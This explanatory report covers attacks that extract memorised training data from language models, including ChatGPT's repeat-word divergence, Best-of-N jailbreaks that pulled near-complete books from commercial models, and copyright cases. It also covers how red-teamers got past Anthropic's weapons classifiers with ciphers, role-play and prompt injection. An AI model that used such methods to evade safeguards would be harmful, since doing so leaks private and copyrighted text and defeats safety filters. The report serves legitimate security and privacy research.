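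## Extracting training data from ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, researchers found a prompt that made ChatGPT reproduce far more of its training text than ordinary tests had suggested it could. OpenAI has since blocked the attack, and the model is long out of date, but the attack exposed a weakness in how researchers and developers tested for memorised text.

### How models memorise text

Each time a passage comes up in pre-training, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more likely. One adjustment usually leaves little trace of the passage. If the passage appears on a thousand web pages, or the developer trains on the same data several times, the adjustments add up. Eventually the model may give nearly all the probability to the correct next token at every step, so it can reproduce the passage.

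Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that text repeated more often in the training data was easier to extract, and that larger models tended to emit more training data. They extracted nearly a gigabyte of training text from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that compresses to a few gigabytes. They estimated that this text takes up about 10% of the model's capacity.

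Deleting duplicates from the training data did not reduce copying in a test of Pythia, an open model. The researchers generated a billion tokens from each of two versions. The version trained on de-duplicated data produced 1.31 million distinct 50-token copies of training text, and the ordinary version produced 1.28 million. They think the de-duplication was too coarse.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first part of a passage from its training data, often 50 tokens. If the model continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, the passage is "discoverably" memorised. An outsider without the training data can't run this test, so Nasr and colleagues call a passage "extractable" if such an outsider can find any prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. They required a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. They had found no overlap longer than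 25 tokens between recent news articles and older web text, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe.

They compared the two definitions on 16,647 training passages and GPT-Neo 6B. The prefix test found 30.1% of the passages. An attack that generated several hundred billion tokens by prompting the model with random snippets of Wikipedia found 14.5%. The attack missed almost two thirds of the passages that the prefix test found, but found 618 that the prefix test missed.

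### Models that return only a label

A spam filter may retain traces of the emails it was trained on, but it outputs only "spam" or "not spam", so no query can make it reproduce one. It may still reveal whether a particular email was in its training data, and finding this out is called membership inference.

The attack works because models often fit their training records better than new ones. Someone who already has a record can submit it and see whether the model is unusually confident. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes how attackers can learn what to look for by training "shadow models" on data they chose. If the target model returns only labels, the attacker can submit many slightly altered copies of the record and count how often the label changes. Training records tend to keep their label through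 larger changes.

If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. However, the attacker must already have the record and be able to see the model's answers. An outsider therefore can't carry out this attack if the model runs as a nightly batch job that sends its results only to the hospital's staff.

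### The attack on ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues first tried their Wikipedia snippets on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT's API at the time. A chat model replies to a message rather than continuing it, so they had to ask it to continue the snippet. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens it produced belonged to 50-token copies of web text. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

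The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word without stopping. It repeated the word several hundred times and then "diverged", producing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. With this method, the model produced training text about 150 times as often as with the snippets. The best words worked over 100 times as well as the worst.

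The researchers tentatively suggest that repetition may have made ChatGPT disregard its instructions, as if a new text had begun. Developers join training documents end to end, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. When the researchers fed LLaMA 7B a long run of one token, its internal state came to resemble the state at the start of a new text. But LLaMA 7B did not output training data when it diverged, so the explanation is only partial.

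Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for $200. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version, reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, although its introduction still gives the older figure. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and a Bitcoin address. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters.

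The model produced 93% of these passages only once, which suggests that many more remained. A statistical estimate put the total at at least 1.5 million sequences of 50 tokens. The researchers thought the true number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This larger figure assumes ChatGPT would keep producing new passages in the same pattern as GPT-Neo 6B, which the researchers had been able to query far more.

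The attack needed only the text of the replies, not probability scores. The queries did not depend on earlier answers, so an attacker could have sent them all at once. The main limitation was that the attacker could not choose what to extract.

### Telling copies from inventions

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers needed another way to recognise it. They combined four large public datasets into nine terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and built an index that could quickly find any string. Building the index and running all the searches for the paper took three weeks on one large cloud machine.

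The researchers also searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their own collection, so the automatic count probably missed about half of the copied text.

An attacker without such an index could use membership inference. Nasr and colleagues tested for text that the model predicts well but an ordinary compression program cannot shrink much. They report that over 30% of the outputs this test selected were on the web. Since 150 of 494 is already 30%, it isn't clear how much the test helped.

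Of 15,000 outputs the researchers examined for personal information, 16.9% contained details, such as names, telephone numbers, addresses and birthdays, that they could match to existing web text. When an output appeared to contain personal information, the information was real 85.8% of the time. The 2025 version reports a narrower automated count, which found telephone numbers and email addresses in 9.5% of outputs.

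The researchers confirmed details by finding them online, so every detail they confirmed was already available there. This makes the leak less serious than the percentages suggest. But the same method could not have identified text from private or licensed sources, where a leak could do more damage.

### What alignment training had hidden

ChatGPT's low score with ordinary prompts could mean that the model had memorised little, or that its alignment training, which includes refusal training, kept memorised text out of its replies.

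Nasr and colleagues could distinguish the two because they now had passages they knew the model had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% correctly, while the instruct model completed 75% from the same prefixes. The prefix test had missed most of the text that ChatGPT had already produced under the attack.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary of their work, concludes that even the best existing tests would have missed the problem almost completely. It recommends testing the base model (the model before alignment training), the aligned model and the finished product. A few of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users noticed the strange behaviour in August 2023 but did not realise that the text came from the training data.

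The 2025 version adds evidence from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. OpenAI let customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo, and the researchers used 1,000 passages they had already extracted to teach it to continue text. This cost about $3 and raised the share of copied text in the model's output from 0.08% to 16.9%, with none of it taken from the 1,000 examples. An attacker who can only send queries could not do this, but the result shows that much of the memorised text was still in the model. GPT-4 gave similar results.

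The original attack worked far less well on other models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but the researchers spent $113 and recovered text from only 23 training documents. They also made 12 open models diverge, but these rarely reproduced training data. Therefore, a failed attack on another chatbot, or a low rate like the 0.4% that Unit 42 measured, doesn't show how much the model has memorised.

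### OpenAI's response

The researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August. They published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day wait. According to 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused when reporters then tried the attack. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters' request for comment.

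Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that the terms did not explicitly prohibit them.

OpenAI also began filtering repetitive prompts sent through its API. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how their security team at Dropbox found a gap in this filter and extracted training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team reported the gap on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI had widened the filter by 29 January.

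*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had warned of this kind of problem. It distinguishes an exploit, such as the repetitive request, from the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised text and can be made to diverge. A filter blocks the exploit but leaves the vulnerability in place. It is still worth having when outsiders can reach the model only through the provider's servers. OpenAI could close the Dropbox gap within days, which nobody could do for a model that people had already downloaded.

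### From a probability to a number of queries

The prefix test usually takes the most likely token at each step, so it gives one yes-or-no answer per passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss memorized passages. In one of its examples, the most likely token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The next correct token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. Picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead gave a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

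Hayes and colleagues therefore call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If q is the chance of success on a single query, the repetition formula gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In the example above, q is 0.162. An attacker needs 14 queries to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage, because log(0.1) / log(0.838) is 13.03, which rounds up to 14.

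| Chance per query | Queries for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 | 27 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

A developer doesn't have to send all these queries to find q. One pass through the model gives the probability of each correct token, and their product is q, the probability of the whole continuation. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, q is about 61%. At 95% per token it falls to 7.7%, and at 80% to about one in 70,000. Small changes in how well a model has learned a passage can determine whether extraction is practical.

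Hayes and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of several open models. The usual one-try test extracted 1.3% of the emails from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and enough random tries extracted about 9%. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the share rose from 3.1% to 16%.

Few of these extra successes were lucky guesses. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 queries, the smaller model could produce 4.4% of the training emails but only 0.3% of emails it had never seen.

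With few queries, random tries did worse than the one-try test. The smaller model needed more than 17 queries per email before it had an even chance of producing as many emails as the one-try test found. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could use rate limits to keep the number of queries below what an attacker needs, though an attacker with several accounts could get around them.

An attacker can also combine results from different prompts, model sizes and stages of training. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that this could extract up to twice as much training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the (n, p) measure to diffusion language models, which do not have to generate tokens from left to right.

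### Choosing among the candidates

Fourteen queries may produce the true passage along with 13 wrong ones. An attacker who can't check the candidates elsewhere might use membership inference to pick out the one that came from the training data.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on GPT-Neo 1.3B. For each of 1,000 prefixes, they generated 20 continuations and ranked them. The simplest ranking, which chose the continuation with the highest probability under the model, found the exact training text for up to 50.7% of prefixes. Most of the more elaborate membership tests did about as well, some did slightly better, and some did worse. All of these methods required token probabilities, which many APIs no longer return.

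The 50.7% figure probably overstates how easily ordinary text can be extracted. The same model's one-try rate in the Enron tests was below 1%, so the benchmark's passages seem unusually easy to extract.

### Extraction from confused models

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that a model was about to recite training text. They sent 500 repetitive requests to Llama 2 70B and measured the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. The model diverged in 78% of cases. Before it produced memorised text, its entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Divergent replies without memorised text generally lacked such a long, high spike.

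The researchers then searched for inputs that would keep the model as uncertain as possible. Up to 22.2% of these inputs made Llama 2 70B produce memorised text. They first fine-tuned the aligned model Llama 3 70B on questions paired with wrong answers, and its rate then reached 18.8%.

Both attacks require the model's parameters, so an outsider who can only query a commercial chatbot couldn't run them directly. But the provider could watch for the same rise in entropy while its model writes a reply. Ko and colleagues found that high entropy does not always lead to memorised text, so this would give some false alarms.

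### A worst-case measure for APIs

The (n, p) measure depends on the settings used to generate the text, and an attacker may find better ones. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure that covers the worst case. An API is (l, b)-inextractable for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to extract any l-token passage of those texts. That is 8 queries if b is 3 and about a million if b is 20.

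To estimate b, they use the rank of each correct token. The most likely token can have a probability of up to 100%, but the second most likely can never exceed 50%, and the one ranked r can never exceed 1/r. The chance of producing the whole passage is therefore at most

1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

In the example from Hayes and colleagues, one of the 50 correct tokens ranked second and the rest ranked first. The probability of generating all 50 in one query is therefore at most one half, which means at least two queries on average. Their settings would take about six. If ten tokens had ranked fourth and the rest first, the limit would be one in 4^10, or about a million queries.

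This is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes an attacker who knows the text before the passage and can choose the best settings for extracting it, which in practice would require knowing the ranks of the correct tokens. The most easily extracted passage also determines b for the entire protected set. A developer who wants to know whether any passage is at risk needs such a limit, but it is a poor guide to how much text an ordinary attacker would obtain.

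### What differential privacy guarantees

Filters and rate limits leave memorised text in the model. Differential privacy instead limits how much the model can learn from any one training record. Training involves chance, so the same data could produce many different models. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ.

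This directly limits membership inference. If a record has an even chance of having been in the training data and δ is negligible, no attacker can guess correctly more than 73% of the time with ε = 1, or more than 52.5% with ε = 0.1.

To get this guarantee, developers usually cap each example's effect on every training step and add random noise. The noise hides individual examples, but it also obscures useful patterns, especially those that appear in only a few examples. Developers therefore need more computing power and data to reach the same quality, or must accept a worse model. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

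Even then, as Liu and colleagues show, differential privacy does not ensure that a passage is hard to extract. It limits how much the training record improves an attacker's chances, not how high those chances are to begin with. If p₀ is the chance of guessing a passage without the model, the limit on reconstructing it is

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

With ε = 1 and negligible δ, a random telephone number with a one-in-a-million chance of being guessed would still have less than a three-in-a-million chance. For a famous passage that someone could already guess 30% of the time, the limit would be 54%. This may be acceptable for privacy, since the passage is already well known, but not for a publisher who wants to prevent copying.

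Repeated text also weakens the guarantee, which normally applies to one record at a time. If ten records contain the same telephone number, removing all ten can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^(10ε). When ε = 1, that factor is about 22,000, compared with about 2.7 for a single record.

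## Extracting whole books from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract chosen books by sending a model a book's opening words and trying to get the rest. One model output nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers who got ChatGPT to output training data in 2023 could not choose which text they got.

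The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They used the public APIs, which returned text but no probability scores. All four models now have much stronger successors.

The study tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. Most came from an earlier study, which found that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised them heavily. The results show what can happen with books that models are likely to have memorised, not with a typical book.

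### A probe, then requests to continue

In the first phase, the researchers split a book's opening sentence or two into two parts, gave the model the first part, and asked it to continue the text word for word. This phase succeeded if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the second part in one unbroken run of words. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used Best-of-N, trying up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the instruction.

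In the second phase, a program repeatedly asked the model to continue. These requests contained no more of the book, so any further text came from the model. The program stopped when the model refused or returned a message that the book had ended, when the API returned an error, or when the program reached the maximum number of requests.

A single query could not have extracted a whole book, because API replies have a maximum length. In early tests, Claude also sometimes refused when the researchers allowed longer replies, so they limited it to 250 tokens at a time, a little under 200 words, and built up the text over many requests. Each request included the conversation so far, so the model's own output kept extending the prefix it had to continue. The usual prefix test stops after 50 tokens.

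This also made the method fragile. In most runs the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then started generating text that wasn't in the book, and the program had no more of the book to prompt it with.

An attacker can send the Best-of-N tries all at once, but has to send the requests to continue one after another. The Harry Potter run on Claude took 480 of these requests, which would take 80 minutes at ten seconds per reply. At one reply a night, the run would take about 16 months, even if the attacker could read the results. Someone who already had the first sentence of every chapter could save time by extracting the chapters in parallel.

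### Measuring near-verbatim copying

A model that reproduces a whole book will usually get a few words or punctuation marks wrong, so the researchers could not require an exact match. They used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = m / (length of the book in words)

Here m is the number of words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds it in four steps:

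1. It looks for runs of words that are identical in the book and the model's output, and that come in the same order in both.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining passages if no more than ten words separate them, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It counts the identical words in what is left, but not the words in the gaps.

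Suppose a model tries to reproduce a 1,000-word chapter. It gets 300 words right, changes one, gets the next 200 right, and then writes its own text except for a correct 60-word passage near the end. The first two runs count as one passage with 500 matching words. The 60-word passage is too short to count, so near-verbatim recall is 50%.

The measure is deliberately strict. It requires matches of at least 100 words, whereas in 2023 Nasr and colleagues accepted matches of about 38 words as evidence of memorisation. It also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order. As a check, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late to be in any of their training data. All four models failed the first phase.

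### How much of each book came out

These are the results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the second phase, but the first was cheap.

| Model | Tries in first phase | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (no jailbreak) | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
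| Grok 3 | 1 (no jailbreak) | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall for the same book, from 92.3% for Claude to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of George Orwell's *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most attempts recovered far less. According to the appendix, 38 runs on in-copyright books reached the second phase, and 30 of them recovered 10% or less. For five of the eleven in-copyright books, no model produced more than 10%. For one of those five, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, the first phase failed on every model.

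A low percentage of a very long novel can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok came to about 3,700 words.

Claude's run was expensive mainly because every request resent the text generated so far. It used about 29 million input tokens to produce about 118,000 output tokens. Total input grows roughly with the square of the output length, so extracting half the book would have taken about a quarter as many input tokens.

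The number of tries in the first phase may overstate the effort an attacker needs. Claude gave its best reply on the sixth try for six of the twelve books that reached the second phase, and on the twenty-third try for three others. The program can replay its alterations from a random seed, so the same few altered instructions probably worked on several books. If so, an attacker who had found one could start the next book with it instead of searching again.

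### Why the four figures are not a ranking

Ahmed and colleagues warn against concluding that Claude memorised more than the others, or that GPT-4.1 is the safest. They tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, and each figure comes from a single run. They also jailbroke only two of the four models, and using the Best-of-N jailbreak on Gemini or Grok might have changed the results.

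Gemini's recall of the Harry Potter book changed substantially when the researchers varied two settings that discourage a model from repeating itself. They used the combination that worked best on that book for all the others, although it was not always the best for them. The reported Gemini runs on Harry Potter together cost $171.26, so the $2.44 in the table is the price for someone who already knows which settings work.

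GPT-4.1 reproduced text from the first chapter and then refused to continue, so its 4.0% figure reflects where it stopped rather than how much it had memorised. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and repeated refused requests after a delay. GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had already refused several times.

The product around the model also affected how much text could be extracted. In an early test, the ChatGPT website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could not reliably get through the API. A developer who tests only the API could therefore underestimate what people can extract through the chat window.

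### Disclosure

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, which the researchers do not name. They published in January 2026.

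Some safeguards worked at first. Google's API sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to its rules on reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers changed their settings and wording. But the program could often send hundreds of requests to continue the same book without triggering a filter. Each request looked harmless by itself, and a provider would have had to examine the whole conversation to see that the model was reproducing a book.

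### Song lyrics and simple prompts

The effort needed to extract a book complicates copyright holders' case, because a provider can argue that it hasn't made a text available if people can get it only through jailbreaks and thousands of tries. In two US cases decided in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, judges found that training can be fair use, which is copying that US law permits without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued didn't show in either case that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

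Extracting text took much less effort in a German case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts word for word in response to simple requests. According to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to stop, provide information and pay damages. It dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

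OpenAI had argued that its models store statistical patterns, not particular texts. Chambers, a legal directory, reports that the company also argued that users' prompts produce the outputs and that it does not control them. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court held instead that a model that has memorised a text already contains a reproduction of it under copyright law. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the company had chosen the training data and built and operated the system. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court saw a user's prompt as merely triggering the model's internal processes.

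The number of tries affects these two holdings differently. If the copy inside the model is an infringement, a jailbreak only serves to prove that the copy exists, and it shouldn't matter much whether that took one request or 5,000. The holding about outputs depends more on the prompts being simple. Someone who sends thousands of altered instructions to defeat a refusal contributes more to the result than someone who asks for the words of a song. The Munich court did not have to decide who would be responsible for output obtained through thousands of such instructions.

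The judgment is not final. Ahmed and colleagues described it as under appeal in January 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory says that the decision concerns only the nine lyrics, and that the court referred to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the European Court of Justice could clarify the relevant EU law.

### The New York Times and its examples

The parties in the New York case have argued from the start about how much effort it takes to extract text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, with examples of ChatGPT reproducing chunks of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such copying was a "rare bug". It also said that the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts (Insurance Journal, 2024).

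This is a fair objection to using the examples as evidence of how ChatGPT normally behaves, because a list of successes without the failures doesn't show how many attempts were made. OpenAI was still pursuing the point in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), it asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the newspaper's exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it.

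The objection is weaker against the claim that the model memorised the articles. Repeated attempts make a memorised passage more likely to appear, but they hardly help a model guess hundreds of words of an article it has never seen. How much of the text the prompt supplied also matters. In their main tests, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models only a few words of each book, so they could attribute nearly everything else to memorisation.

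Other publishers have joined the litigation, including the owners of the Chicago Tribune and CNET. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled on three of the cases, brought by the Times, a group of eight newspapers that includes the Chicago Tribune, and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting. He refused to dismiss their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to copyright infringement by users. At that stage, he had to assume that the publishers' factual allegations were true (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025).

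The parties have since tested them. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, presents results from four kinds of test:

| Test | Result, according to OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Search of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of word-for-word copying |
| More than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 articles | No copying |
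| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | An average of 2.3% of each article |
| More than 250 million prompts by the publishers' experts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with an average of under 4.4% of each |

OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts needed non-public models and settings that the ordinary chat product does not offer. It reports even less copying in a parallel case brought by authors. It found text from their books in at most 0.00007% of conversations, typically a few dozen words at a time, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

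The publishers dispute the sample of conversations, and in July they asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI made billions of conversations impossible to search by deleting or compressing them, and that it replaced millions of those the publishers had requested. They also want the court to find that complete records would have shown substantial copying.

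Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. According to PPC Land, the experts' opening reports drew on 108 million conversations and identified 68 alleged cases of copying. That is a lower rate than in the 20 million, but it doesn't show what the deleted conversations contained.

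### What the numbers measure

Even if the sample is sound, it measures how often ordinary users receive copied text, not how much a determined person could extract. Few people ask a chatbot to recite an old newspaper article, so copying could be rare in the logs even if the model had memorised a great deal.

OpenAI's averages can also be low even if a few works are heavily copied. In the book experiments, Gemini's average recall over the ten in-copyright books that reached the second phase was about 9%, yet it reproduced around three quarters of one of them. Similarly, an average of under 4.4% could include some articles reproduced almost in full. There could be many such articles, since 1% of the roughly six million that the Times has listed in the lawsuit would be 60,000.

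US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI relies on the 2015 Google Books decision, which allowed Google to scan books and show short excerpts in search results. The plaintiffs' experts in that case had extracted 16% of a book, and the court still found fair use. OpenAI argues that its own figure of 4.4% is well below that.

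GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of the Harry Potter book, which is also below 16%, but Gemini, Grok and Claude reproduced far more than 16%. A provider whose model reproduces most of a novel in response to plain requests could not make OpenAI's comparison for that novel.

Effort matters more when a court considers the market. Hardly anyone would spend $120 and send 738 requests to get an imperfect copy of a novel that costs far less in a shop, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. But Gemini produced most of the same book for $2.44 without a jailbreak, and others can reuse settings that work once someone finds them. A court that counted only the tries before the first success would overstate how hard the text is to get afterward.

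The New York court may not reach this question soon. PPC Land reports that the publishers' September motion asks for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft, because they want the dispute over the deleted conversations decided before they press that claim against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked for a ruling that training on the articles was fair use, and the US Department of Justice filed a statement in support. The judge could rule on fair use without deciding how many tries make a text unavailable. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a decision.

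## Anthropic's classifiers under public attack

Few people have a harmless reason to ask for help with a chemical weapon, so a filter can separate these requests from ordinary ones more easily than it can tell someone extracting a novel from someone who wants help with writing. Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with safety classifiers built specifically to catch such weapons requests, and it has paid people to try to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version.

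The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without scientific training needs detailed, correct help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could retry a failed step, so it isn't an estimate of the risk. It does show why one technique that works on every step is more useful to an attacker than several that each work on a few.

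### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" in the name is a list of written rules about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every permitted and forbidden category, and then answers them.
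2. Other programs translate and reword these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The researchers add a pool of harmless material to reduce false alarms.
4. They train two language models on the labelled examples, one to check requests and the other to check replies.

To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

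The input classifier reads the whole request. Its training data includes attempts to set up a secret code, because the output classifier receives only the reply and might miss harmful content written in that code. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Judging the full reply would be easier, but users would have to wait until it was finished to see any of it.

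The first prototype was far too strict for everyday use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. A later version used smaller models as classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. That version covered only chemical weapons. A system that used the same methods to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

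In an automated test of the chemical-weapons version, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included attacks designed to get around classifiers, but none could change in response to a block, so Anthropic needed people to test attacks that adapt.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic ran two human tests of the first generation of its classifiers. The private test lasted two months and used the strict prototype. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, received 800 applications, and 405 people were invited. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

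| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Answered every question | Nobody | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the bounty, an answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

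One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair as a judgement of how well they recognise harmful text, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

No one got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged that only the team had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's technique was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer had to go into the prompt for the last one. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no single technique that met the contest's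 definition of a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection.

Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the figure of 339 participants probably leaves out many who tried but never passed it.

Later accounts sometimes confuse these results. The Decoder (2025) reported on the challenge while it was still running, when one person had answered all eight questions but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the next generation of classifiers that its bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. This must refer to the public challenge, because the private bounty found none. The difference matters because the system in the private bounty refused almost half of ordinary traffic, so it could not have been sold as a general chatbot.

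### What participants saw after each try

In both tests, participants could see whether the system had blocked them and could read any reply that got through. When a reply stopped partway, the stopping point also gave them a clue. If a reply can stop after any of 256 tokens, that point could reveal up to eight bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a block before the reply starts.

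Few participants could have judged whether a technical answer was good enough, so they depended on the organisers to do so. In the bounty, the organisers told them which of their submitted answers had passed, but not the scores. For most of the programme, participants could then revise and resubmit a report once.

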